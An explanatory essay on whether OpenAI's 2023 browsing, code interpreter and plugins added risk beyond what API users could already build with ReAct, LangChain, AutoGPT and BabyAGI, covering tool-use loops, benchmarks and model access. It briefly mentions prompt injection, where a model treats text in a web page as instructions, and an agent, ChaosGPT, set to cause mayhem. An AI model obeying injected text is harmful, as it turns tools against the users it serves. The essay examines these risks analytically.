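# Did third-party frameworks make official browsing and plugins for language models a small added risk?

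## What is the argument, and who made it?

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, would be able to read live web pages, run computer code, and use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart through add-ons called plugins. Until then, ChatGPT could answer only from its training and what the user typed. The news alarmed some people who follow AI safety, because a company that often spoke of caution now seemed to be connecting its models to the internet.

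Others were not worried. They pointed out that any programmer with a paid account could already connect OpenAI's models to the web and to code, and that some had done it. If they were right, the launch was an official version of something people could already do, and most of its risk was not new.

### A model writes text, and another program acts on it

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), that the only thing a model can do out of the box is "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text.

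When a model "searches the web", it writes a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program detects the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This arrangement is called tool use, and it still works this way. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

In *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work*, published four days after the launch, Microsoft engineer Marco Cardoso (2023) described an imitation plugin he had built, in which the model only wrote text and his bot did everything else. His prompt described a to-do-list service and told the model to put any web request between two markers. When a user asked for their top five to-dos, the model replied with a web address between the markers. The bot detected the markers, fetched the data without showing the user any of this,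 and sent the data back to the model as though the user had typed it. The model then wrote out the list.

OpenAI's current guide for programmers, *Function calling*, describes the same loop in five steps: the program sends the model the question and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the program runs the code, the program sends back the output, and the model writes its answer.

Whoever writes the surrounding program therefore decides what the model's text can do. Cardoso quickly noticed that, although he had described one service to the model, it could write the address of any other server on the internet, so he restricted his bot to that service's address.

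Chat products and APIs also differ in who writes the program around the model. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the company writes it, and the user types and reads. An API is a paid interface through which a developer's own program sends text to the company's model and receives text back, and the developer writes everything around that exchange. As Cardoso put it, the call to the model is just one step in building a chatbot, and the developer controls both what goes into the model and what the end user sees. So in early 2023, a person with only the ChatGPT website had a model with no tools, while a person with API access and some programming skill could give the same company's models any tools they wanted.

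### What OpenAI announced

The announcement covered two tools that OpenAI ran itself and a larger number that other companies supplied.

The browser searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and fetched pages as text. It could read pages but not fill in forms, and it showed the user which sites it had visited. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT looked up the latest Oscars and then wrote a poem about them. The code interpreter let the model write Python programs and run them in a closed environment without internet access. A session lasted as long as the conversation, so later code could build on earlier code, and users could upload files and download the results. OpenAI suggested using it for mathematical problems, data analysis and converting files between formats.

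The first third-party plugins came from twelve partners: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. To make one, a company described its service in a standard machine-readable format and added a short file saying what the plugin was for. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT put that description into the text the model read, and the model could then write requests to the service. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* quoted OpenAI as saying that the model acts as "an intelligent API caller". The loop is the same as in Cardoso's to-do list, with OpenAI's servers doing what his bot did. OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which developers could run on their own machines so that ChatGPT could search their files, notes and emails.

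Little of this reached the public on the first day. OpenAI began with people from a waiting list, giving priority to a small number of developers and to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and planned wider access as it learned from use. (It later replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions.)

The change on 23 March was to the product. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, wrote that day that plugins made ChatGPT more interesting as a general-purpose tool, when before it had been only an interface to a language model. Browsing, code interpreter and plugins were first-party products, meaning tool features that the model's maker builds and offers itself. The sceptics' whole case depends on comparing them with third-party frameworks, which are software that outsiders write to connect someone else's model to tools.

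### The argument

The fullest version of the argument came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news. Most of his post about the launch is scathing. He mocked OpenAI's safety assurances and thought it reckless to connect a model to people's private accounts. But under a heading about ships that have sailed, he asked whether the launch added much risk beyond what developers' access had already brought. If GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, really was dangerous once connected to everything, he argued, then the danger had already arrived, because users with API access could do everything OpenAI was now doing with slightly more effort. They could call the model from any Python program and run it in any loop they liked.

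The passage begins with an "if", and it never concludes that a connected model is safe. Mowshowitz dates the danger to the opening of the API instead of the later launch of plugins, so someone who thinks OpenAI should never have sold API access to GPT-4 can agree with the whole passage.

He also disapproved of the launch. He wrote that even if it added little risk, everyone had learned something from it about how much weight the people involved put on safety.

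The same thought appeared elsewhere in shorter, rougher forms. On 24 March David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad (2023), pointed to what looked like a contradiction. OpenAI had cut off the code interpreter's internet access for safety, while its partnership with Zapier, a service that links web applications, let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. One reply asked, "What's something that this enables that wasn't already possible with the API?" This is not yet an argument, but it too shifts the discussion from whether plugins are dangerous to whether they are more dangerous than what came before. Another reply went further, observing that a model affects the real world through the humans who read it, with or without tools, though by that reasoning almost any new feature can seem to add nothing new.

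On the product-listing site Product Hunt, a user called Aravs wrote "You could already do this" under Meiko's *ChatGPT just announced plug-ins*. Aravs reasoned that a developer could fetch the data and insert it into the model's text by hand, and that it would take up the same room in the model's limited memory either way. Aravs was complaining that plugins weren't new and did not mention risk, so the comment is hard to count as a defence of the launch.

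With the unspoken step filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. People with API access could already connect OpenAI's models to the web, to code and to other services.
2. The official browsing, code interpreter and plugins do the same thing.
3. A release adds risk only if it adds something that was not there before.
4. So the launch added little risk.

A baseline is the situation we compare an action with to judge what difference it made. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what the baseline already contains. Mowshowitz's baseline was a world in which developers have API access, and the argument's conclusion is that the marginal risk of the launch was small against that baseline.

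Each step needs its own kind of evidence, but people arguing about plugins have tended to offer one kind as if it settled every step.

The evidence for what API users could already do is dated code and documentation, and the best of it predates the launch. In *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, Willison showed on 17 March, six days before the announcement, that "a few dozen lines of Python" could connect the model behind ChatGPT to Wikipedia and a calculator. Cardoso's bot is weaker evidence because he built it after the launch, using OpenAI's published samples as a guide. It shows that API access was enough for the job, but leaves open whether anyone had already thought of doing it that way.

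A resemblance in outline does not show that the official products did "the same thing" as home-made ones. The right test would give one model the same tasks through an official connection and a home-made one, and count how often each succeeds. Cardoso acknowledged that he knew nothing about how OpenAI had really built plugins, called his own attempt "somewhat successful", and mentioned many rounds of trial and error before the prompt worked. If a home-made connection failed half the time and an official one failed one time in twenty, both could search the web, but the home-made one would be too unreliable to run a business on.

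The claim that a release adds risk only if it adds something new is about how to count added risk, so no experiment can establish it. Its meaning depends on what "something new" covers. If the phrase covers only capabilities that existed nowhere before, then giving millions of people a tool that a few thousand programmers had built for themselves counts as adding no risk. If it also covers new users, or new habits among existing users, the claim is much easier to accept but much less useful to the sceptic, because offering tools to ChatGPT's customers plainly brings new users. Adoption figures are therefore very important, but only under the broader meaning.

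In principle, one could check the conclusion by comparing records of harm from tool-using models before and after the launch to see whether the official products changed the trend. Taken strictly, the three premises imply no added risk at all. The word "little" in the conclusion comes from the concession that the home-made route took slightly more effort. How much this concession weakens the argument depends on how many people the extra effort had been keeping out.

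Someone can accept that the systems are alike and still worry about all of them, as Willison did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* quoted a passage in which he grouped home-made loops, the third-party program Auto-GPT and ChatGPT plugins as examples of one kind of system, in which a model gains the power to trigger tools. That is very nearly the sceptics' second premise. But he was discussing prompt injection, where a model wrongly treats text in a web page or document as instructions, and he thought that tools turned this flaw from a curiosity into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

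### What OpenAI said

OpenAI did not make the argument in its announcement. The closest it came was to say that many developers were "experimenting with similar ideas", but it drew no conclusion about risk from this. The remark was part of a sentence about demand, in which OpenAI also said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, and attributed both the requests and the experiments to the range of possible uses.

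The phrase also covers less home-made tinkering than it seems to. *ChatGPT Plug-ins*, a blog post by Michael Tsai (2023) from the following month, reproduced the passage with its four original links. Two led to research papers, a third to Adept, a start-up with its own action-taking model, and only the last to LangChain, a third-party framework of the kind the sceptics had in mind.

OpenAI wrote, however, that connecting models to outside tools brings "significant new risks". It warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, make fraudsters and other abusers more capable, and extend a model's mistakes to areas where it had not acted before. OpenAI described several safeguards and gave these risks as a reason for the gradual rollout.

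This need not contradict Mowshowitz. OpenAI was comparing a model that has tools with one that has none, while Mowshowitz was comparing official tools with those that programmers could already attach, so a risk can be new by OpenAI's comparison but not by his. Still, OpenAI listed API users among those who would get plugins later, after an early trial, which suggests that the company expected plugins to offer something useful even to them.

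### Four ways the risk could still rise

Mowshowitz did not leave his question hanging. He named four ways in which the official launch could add risk even though API access came first:

- It makes the results easier for ordinary users to get. They no longer need to know how to code, they are more willing to trust the tool, and it becomes the default.
- It makes plugins easier to create and more rewarding to create, so people will build many more of them.
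- It could lead everyone into very bad habits.
- OpenAI could train the model to use plugins efficiently, where an outside developer has to keep explaining each tool in the prompt.

Mowshowitz missed the last of these at first, assuming that OpenAI simply described each plugin to the model in text, much as Cardoso did. He revised the post after a reader objected and pointed him to an account of the Wolfram plugin by Stephen Wolfram, whose company made the plugin. In the revised post, he called the official version substantially stronger than improvised alternatives. He still doubted that it was a large fundamental shift from what a determined user could already do, but he expected the practical impact to be huge.

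## What could an API user connect a model to before the official launch?

By 23 March 2023, a programmer with an ordinary OpenAI account could connect a model to a search engine, a Python shell or a computer's command line and, with Zapier's approval, to thousands of web applications. Code and documentation from before the launch show this, so the first step of the sceptics' argument is mostly right. The one big gap is that Mowshowitz was writing about GPT-4, which most programmers could not yet use through the API.

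Researchers had already been giving language models tools for a few years. WebGPT, which OpenAI researchers built in 2021, answered questions by searching and reading web pages, and SayCan used a language model to propose a robot's next action. But Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, pointed out that WebGPT had learned to browse through expensive training on human feedback. Someone who only sends prompts to a model cannot train it this way. The ReAct method needed no training, and both LangChain's developers and Willison later copied it.

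### One question through a ReAct loop

ReAct prompting has a model reason in writing, take an action and read the result, then repeat. Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions. It could search Wikipedia for an article and get back the first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page and get the next sentence containing it, or finish by giving an answer.

The prompt introduced these actions through six questions that the researchers had worked through by hand. One of them asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The worked solution runs like this:

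1. The opening thought is a plan: search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area its eastern sector extends into, then find that area's elevation.
2. The first action is a search for "Colorado orogeny". The text that comes back defines the term but leaves out the eastern sector.
3. The next action looks up "eastern sector" on the same page and finds that it extends into the High Plains.
4. A search for "High Plains" brings back only a notice that the name covers two different regions, so the next search is for "High Plains (United States)".
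5. That article puts the elevation at around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last action finishes with this range.

A new question follows the examples, and the model has to write the thoughts and actions for it. The surrounding program identifies each action by its name and brackets, runs it on Wikipedia, adds the result to the prompt as an observation, and calls the model again with the whole transcript so far. The program repeats this until the model writes the finishing action or reaches the step limit, which the researchers set at seven for questions like this one.

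In the loop, the model reads each result before writing the next request, so it can correct a search that went wrong, such as the ambiguous one for "High Plains." A program that sent all its searches at once would have returned only a notice about two regions, without the elevation.

Yao and colleagues also define the idea formally. At step *t*, an agent's context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is everything it has observed and done so far. It picks its next action from a set *A* using a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), which gives each action a probability in that context. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all texts the model could write.

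An action from *A*, such as a search, reaches the outside world and returns an observation. An action from *L* is a thought, which returns no observation and only lengthens the context, so that *c*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*c<sub>t</sub>*, *â<sub>t</sub>*). The model reads this longer context before it acts again. Because *L* is unlimited, an agent that started from nothing would have a very hard time learning which thoughts are worth writing. The researchers avoided this problem by using a model that had already learned language, without changing its weights.

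So ReAct adds some text to the prompt and a small program around the model. An API user can supply both.

### How well prompting alone worked

The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model that outsiders could not use at the time. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two or more Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

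| Prompting method | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning without tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Tools without reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best mix of ReAct and reasoning | 35.1 | 64.6 |

These gains are modest. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly worse with access to Wikipedia than when the researchers just asked it the question. On Fever, it scored 4.6 points higher with access than with reasoning alone. The best scores came from combining ReAct with tool-free reasoning, for example by falling back on a majority vote among 21 tool-free attempts when ReAct ran out of steps. Other researchers' systems, trained specially for these tests, scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on Fever.

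The researchers made the Wikipedia tools weak on purpose so that the model would have to find things by reasoning about what to look up. They also examined 200 of the model's attempts by hand to see what went wrong. Access to Wikipedia had mostly stopped the model from making up facts, which accounted for none of ReAct's failures but 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools. It had also given the model new ways to get stuck. Bad reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, including loops where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful, after which the model struggled to get back on track.

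ReAct did much better at tasks that required a series of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a lamp and examining an object under it. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best version of ReAct completed 71% of 134 games. The best tools-only version completed 45%, and a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. On WebShop, an imitation shopping site with over a million real products, ReAct bought something that met every requirement 40% of the time. The best earlier trained system did so about 29% of the time, and human experts about 60%.

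Yao and colleagues report the result that most helps the sceptics in an appendix. They repeated two of the tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, and it beat PaLM on both, scoring 30.8% against 29.4% on a sample of HotpotQA questions and 78.4% against 70.9% on ALFWorld. They also published the code. From 2022, then, an API user had a tested method for tool use and could buy access to a model that worked with it.

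These experiments were safe because the model could not edit Wikipedia or spend real money on WebShop. The researchers warned that a model with wider access might look up private information or do harm. They also found that complicated tasks needed more worked examples than would fit in a prompt.

Later work suggests that ReAct prompting depended more on the choice of examples than these scores imply. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, ran ALFWorld again with four newer models and changed the examples in the prompt. The models completed between 23% and 57% of games when the examples showed the same type of task as the test, but no model got above 7% when both examples showed a different type of task in the same house, and GPT-4 completed none. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed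 how to put away one object and the test required putting away two.

One trivial change, replacing words in the examples with synonyms such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6% but barely affected GPT-3.5-Instruct's. Verma and colleagues also found that all three GPT models did better when the thoughts came in one block at the start instead of between the actions, which casts doubt on the original explanation of why ReAct works.

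For the argument about plugins, the explanation matters less than the effort. If a home-made agent needs new examples for each kind of task, the extra work may not be as slight as Mowshowitz thought, and the user has to repeat it for every new kind. But the critique tested only ALFWorld, a small, unusual game that requires long chains of actions. Looking up a fact or running a calculation takes far fewer steps, and Willison did both with a few dozen lines of Python.

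### What LangChain offered

LangChain saved programmers from writing even those few dozen lines. Its creator, Harrison Chase, noticed common patterns in what people were building with language models and, in his spare time, put them into a package that anyone could install. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) guessed that the first version was about 800 lines long. Chase (2024) recalled in *LangChain's Second Birthday* that its first tagline was "connect LLMs to external sources of computation and data".

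The first release, on 24 October 2022, was about a month before ChatGPT and did less than that tagline suggests. According to LangChain's timeline, this release had a standard way of calling different companies' models and a set of "chains", which are sequences of steps that the programmer fixes in advance. One chain might fetch a document and then have the model answer a question from it. The model did not choose which tool to use or when. In December 2022, the project added its first general-purpose agents, based on ReAct. With these, the model chose a tool and wrote a call to it in a structured format, and LangChain read the call and ran the tool.

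By 15 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the choice of tools was already wide. The project's documentation, LangChain's *Tools* (2023), has entries for:

- four search tools, two of them for Google's results
- a page fetcher, which takes a web address and returns all the text on the page
- a Python shell that keeps its state between commands
- a terminal, which runs any command on the computer
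- Wolfram Alpha, for mathematics and factual questions
- services for weather, news headlines and films

Each entry has a name and a short description, and LangChain put both into the prompt. The description of the page fetcher begins, "A portal to the internet." A programmer picked the tools by name, and the model then chose among them based on their descriptions. These agents could run without worked examples, so the numbers from Verma and colleagues don't directly apply to them.

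Search and page fetching together cover what OpenAI's browser did, and the Python shell covers the code interpreter. LangChain's terminal gave a model more access than anything OpenAI announced, because it ran commands on the programmer's own machine instead of in a closed environment.

The plugins are a more mixed case. Wolfram and Zapier were two of the twelve launch partners. LangChain users could already call Wolfram Alpha by February. On 16 March, a week before the launch, LangChain (2023) announced a connection to Zapier's apps, including Gmail and Slack, for developers who requested access. The sample code was four lines long. In the example, an agent summarised the latest email from a bank and posted the summary to a Slack channel. Before the launch, some developers could therefore get the kind of Zapier connection that worried Dalrymple.

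LangChain's list included no tool for ordering groceries from Instacart or booking a table through OpenTable. A programmer could write a tool for any service that accepted requests from outside programs, but if a company didn't offer that, API access to a language model was no help. OpenAI's partnerships brought in companies willing to build their side of the connection, which the sceptics overlook in the first step of their argument.

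LangChain also made it much easier to start an agent than to finish one that worked. Chase wrote that early users repeatedly said a big obstacle was that language models were unreliable. By the early summer of 2023, he and his colleagues had concluded that their ready-made agents "lacked the reliability developers needed at scale". So in March a programmer could attach all these tools to a model in an afternoon, but the prototype would often have gone wrong.

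### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In a ReAct loop, a person asks a question and the loop stops when the model answers it. With AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs that became famous in April 2023, the user typed in a broad goal, such as growing a business, and the model wrote its own list of tasks.

BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who didn't think of himself as a software developer. On 3 April he posted a list of its three parts, which Everyday AI reproduced. One part carried out tasks, one thought up new ones, and one put them in order of priority. Each part was a call to the same OpenAI model with different instructions. The Machine Mindset (2023), a small blog, described how such a loop runs:

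1. The program takes the first task from the list.
2. It sends the task to OpenAI's model, along with relevant results from earlier tasks.
3. It stores the answer in Pinecone, a database that serves as the program's memory.
4. The model adds new tasks in light of the answer and reorders the list.
5. The program goes back to the top of the list.

Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI did not act on its answers (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, *Fortune*). If the top task was to email ten customers, the model would write text about emailing them and the loop would move on to the next task. Other developers, including LangChain's team, soon made versions that could act on the internet.

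AutoGPT had tools from early on. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, built it to see whether GPT-4 could run a business, and its early project page described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". *On AutoGPT*, by Mowshowitz (TheZvi), explained that it used GPT-4 to create, rank and carry out tasks, with add-ons for browsing the web and an outside memory to track what it had done. Installing it took some technical confidence. In early April, the instructions on the project page called for Python, keys for both OpenAI and Pinecone, and commands typed into a terminal.

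By mid-April, Kahn had found users posting videos in which BabyAGI looked for sales leads and AutoGPT researched products or prepared for podcasts. Several people had used versions of AutoGPT to write, test and debug software. Mowshowitz looked for results the same month and found almost none, with market research the main exception. He noticed "a surprising amount of dead silence" from users who would normally be showing off, and thought the successes were mostly things GPT-4 or Bing could do anyway.

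The two accounts are compatible because people choose which videos to post. Reports from people who had tried the programs on real work are closer to Mowshowitz's view. Gizmodo quoted the AI researcher Jim Fan, who found that AutoGPT could handle some simple, well-defined tasks but was unreliable "most of the time" on harder ones that would be truly useful. According to Gizmodo Australia, BabyAGI users said they got working code after a lot of handholding. On AutoGPT's discussion board, one user complained that every large project ended in a bug or a loop. Yao and colleagues had counted the same kind of loop among ReAct's failures in 2022, and a longer list of tasks gave the model more chances to get stuck in one.

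### Who could use GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, nine days before it announced plugins. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it immediately, up to a cap, but developers had to join a waitlist. OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-4*, that it would invite some of them that day and more over time. They could move up the queue by contributing tests of the model, as OpenAI explained in a forum post, *GPT-4 is OpenAI’s most advanced system (and it's here...)*.

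The GPT-4 API did not become generally available until 6 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). Access went first to developers who had already paid a bill, and newcomers had to wait until later that month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. Millions of developers had asked for access since March.

On the day of the plugin announcement, a subscriber could talk to GPT-4 but not give it their own tools, and an ordinary API user could give tools to any model except GPT-4. Only invited developers could connect their own tools to GPT-4. If Mowshowitz meant GPT-4 when he claimed that API users could already do everything OpenAI was doing, his claim was true only of those developers. He wasn't one of them, and three weeks later he was still joking about having to run AutoGPT on GPT-3.5, like the other "clowns without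 proper access".

GPT-4 was also expensive to run in a loop, because the program sent the growing transcript back to the model at every step and OpenAI charged for all of it. Verma and colleagues used about 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of input to run ReAct on 134 household tasks, such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on a toilet. At GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand tokens, that input would cost over $3 per task. Kahn reported that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni considered runaway bills the most immediate risk with AutoGPT.

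The older models were much easier to get access to and were good enough for many of these uses. Willison built his demonstration on the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had added to its API earlier in March. Nakajima ran all three parts of BabyAGI on text-davinci-003, an even older model.

### What existed on 23 March

| Date | What happened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yao and colleagues publish ReAct, with code for GPT-3 | API users |
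| 24 October 2022 | Chase releases LangChain, with fixed chains | API users |
| December 2022 | LangChain gains agents that choose their own tools | API users |
| By 15 February 2023 | LangChain offers search, page fetching, Python and a terminal | API users |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers and invited developers |
| 16 March 2023 | LangChain connects to Zapier | API users with Zapier's approval |
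| 16 March 2023 | Richards releases an early AutoGPT under another name | Developers, though few noticed |
| 17 March 2023 | Willison publishes his short ReAct program | API users |
| **23 March 2023** | **OpenAI announces browsing, code interpreter and plugins** | **A small group at first** |
| 30 March 2023 | Richards posts the AutoGPT demo | API users, with GPT-4 if invited |
| 1 April 2023 | AutoGPT gains the ability to run its own code | The same |
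| By 3 April 2023 | Nakajima shows BabyAGI | API users |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI opens the GPT-4 API | Developers with a record of payment |

LangChain was available before OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March, which supports the claim that plugins were nothing new. People sometimes cite AutoGPT as well, but Richards posted his demo of it a week after the announcement, too late for it to be part of the baseline.

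Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* traces AutoGPT to a program called EntrepreneurGPT, which Richards released on 16 March and which hardly anyone noticed until the end of the month. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT*, an anonymous history, says the project's code page was created on the same date and dates the code-running feature to 1 April. If both are right, only a rough ancestor of the AutoGPT people remember was public a week before the announcement.

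A later baseline would change this. Most subscribers were still waiting for plugins when AutoGPT took off, so someone who measures from the day they got access can fairly count it. Like Cardoso's bot, AutoGPT is decent evidence of what an API user could have made on 23 March, and Richards needed nothing from the plugin launch to build it.

How much the GPT-4 waitlist weakens the sceptics' argument depends on where the danger is supposed to come from. For Mowshowitz's version, a few invited developers may be enough, because it takes only one person to give an agent a terrible instruction. Within weeks of the AutoGPT demo, somebody made ChaosGPT, an agent told to cause mayhem and destroy the human race. Nothing came of it, and Mowshowitz judged AutoGPT harmless for the time being. He thought it was better for people to try such things with weak agents than to find out later with strong ones.

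## Did the official products make models better at using tools?

The official products probably did make models better at using tools, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. OpenAI could train the model itself to call tools more reliably, which a person writing prompts could not do. In the closest thing to a direct test, GPT-4 with official plugins answered about three times as many questions as GPT-4 running inside AutoGPT. But the two set-ups differed in so many ways that training may explain only a small part of the gap. OpenAI also soon began selling tool-trained models to API users, so third-party frameworks could use them too.

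The sceptics' second premise, that the official products do the same thing as home-made connections, is true of the loop both run. But whether the products made models better at using tools depends on how often that loop ends in a right answer.

### What training can change and a prompt cannot

A model's output depends on the text in front of it and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yao and colleagues' notation for the policy, with the weights θ added, is π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*). Someone who only writes prompts can change *c<sub>t</sub>* for one conversation, while tool-use training changes θ and so affects every later conversation with that model.

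One practical difference is space, because tool descriptions take up part of the context window, the text a model can read at once. A reader who argued with Mowshowitz about this said some plugin descriptions were over 1,000 tokens each, or about an eighth of the window the reader assumed GPT-4 had. Three such plugins would fill more than a third of it before the user had typed anything.

The same reader also argued that a model that misreads a tool's description, or expects too much of a tool that works badly, will probably do the same in the next conversation, because the first one didn't change its weights. A developer who notices can add a warning to the prompt, but this takes up more space and may not work. The model's maker can instead collect thousands of good and bad calls and train on them.

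That is right about separate conversations but too strong about a single one, where a model can read an error message and try again. ReAct depends on this. A developer can also describe a new tool in a prompt the day it comes out, while training on a particular tool goes out of date when the tool changes.

### Did OpenAI train ChatGPT to use plugins?

The reader who objected to Mowshowitz's post insisted that OpenAI must have trained the model to use plugins. When another commenter asked whether OpenAI had said so, the reader admitted to inferring it. The reader argued that plugins wouldn't work without such training, because the model would have to read every plugin's description for every question.

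This inference was weak. Another person in the thread pointed out that users had to switch on each plugin, so the prompt never included descriptions of the rest. Cardoso's to-do-list bot also worked, though imperfectly, with a model he couldn't train.

Stephen Wolfram's account of his company's plugin was better evidence. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023), he wrote that in the last part of its training ChatGPT learns to hold conversations and to recognise when to ask a person or a plugin for something. In particular, it had been "taught when to reach out to the Wolfram plugin".

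Wolfram's engineers had worked with OpenAI's, so he could have known how the model was trained. But he was describing another company's training in an essay for the general public, and he did not explain the data or the method. In the same part of the essay, he also attributes much of the model's tool use to an ordinary prompt.

The plugin could take a question in plain English or a program in Wolfram's programming language. The programs were more powerful, but they had to be exactly right. Wolfram attributed ChatGPT's ability to write them partly to training and partly to feedback. The plugin ran the code, and if it produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again. ChatGPT might also simplify a question or switch from one kind of input to the other. The instructions for all this were in what he called the "plugin prompt".

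Stephen Wolfram compared writing the plugin's prompt to wrangling animals. His team put instructions in capital letters to stop ChatGPT from naming variables in the wrong style, but it sometimes did so anyway. It also invented functions that did not exist. When he pasted in a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but did not use the plugin until he typed "Use Wolfram". If OpenAI had trained the model to recognize when to call this plugin, that training was incomplete.

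Some of the improvement also came from the tool. Wolfram's company set up a version of its service that returned results as text for language models such as ChatGPT to read. A tool's maker can do this without changing the model's weights.

The reader attributed the phrase "an experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins" to OpenAI's announcement, but the text of the announcement doesn't contain it. The text describes only the other method, putting each plugin's documentation in the prompt. The phrase probably has a real source, perhaps a caption or a label in the product, since CMSWire (2023), a trade publication, used nearly the same words in its coverage that week. But it is not enough evidence that OpenAI's announcement described a specially trained model.

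OpenAI's other statements also suggest that the prompt played a large role. Engadget quoted the company as saying that the model works from a technical specification and "a natural-language description of when to use the API". So the plugin's author provided at least some of the guidance on when to use the tool, in English. Willison found the same when he built a plugin for Datasette, his software for publishing databases. He gave ChatGPT a short description and a machine-readable file, and the model worked out the rest, including how to turn the raw results into a readable reply. OpenAI could not have trained the model on every small plugin like his.

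Mowshowitz himself pointed to some evidence for the sceptics' view. People were already getting the new plugins to work with other companies' models, and code for doing so with Anthropic's Claude was public. OpenAI had not trained Claude, so if Claude could use a plugin from its description alone, special training might help but was not necessary.

OpenAI probably trained the model to call tools in general, perhaps with extra training on a few partners' plugins, and relied on the prompt for the details of each plugin. OpenAI knew how to do such training because it had built WebGPT two years earlier, and it named WebGPT as an inspiration for the new browser.

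In his revised post, Mowshowitz wrote that training of this kind was hard to do on your own and impossible to do for other users. He thought it saved space in the context and reduced complexity and confusion. It's doubtful that training saved space for third-party plugins, because their documentation went into the prompt anyway. But it could still have spared developers the extra instructions and worked examples that a home-made agent needed.

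### What 3,000 examples did for smaller models

OpenAI published no before-and-after test of its training, but Yao and colleagues ran a small one on Google's models in 2022. It shows how much training can matter when nothing else changes.

They started with the ReAct loop and the HotpotQA questions. Writing thousands of example solutions by hand would have taken too long, so they had ReAct generate them and kept 3,000 that ended in the correct answer. They trained two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, to reproduce the whole record of thoughts, actions and results when given the question. In the notation above, they adjusted θ to make these successful records more probable.

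Before training, ReAct was the worst of the four methods the researchers tried on the small models, behind even asking the question with no tools. They thought small models had trouble learning to reason and act from a few examples in a prompt. After training on 3,000 examples, ReAct was the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the full 540-billion PaLM.

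The researchers also trained the same models to answer without tools, which worked much worse. They suggested that this kind of training mostly makes a model memorise facts, some of them false, whereas training on searches teaches it how to look things up, a skill it can use on questions it has never seen.

This is good evidence that a company able to train its model could get much better tool use than a customer who could only prompt it. It is weaker evidence about plugins, because the models were trained on the same kind of question and the same three Wikipedia actions they were tested on, while a ChatGPT user might switch on a plugin released long after training. The gains were also for small models that started out bad at ReAct. GPT-4 was much better at following written instructions, so it probably had less to gain.

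The HotpotQA test bears more directly on what OpenAI could add to GPT-4 than the same paper's ALFWorld and WebShop results do, because it kept the model the same and changed only the training. On ALFWorld and WebShop, prompted ReAct beat specially trained agents, even though one of the WebShop agents had learned from 1,012 human demonstrations and then practised on 10,587 more instructions. These results seem to favour prompting over training, but they compare quite different systems. They show that a strong model with a good prompt can beat a trained specialist.

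### Plugins against AutoGPT

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), published eight months after the launch. It is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. One of the easier questions is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government health website. To answer a harder one, an assistant has to identify the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, then find which member of that person's astronaut group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was, leaving out members who never went.

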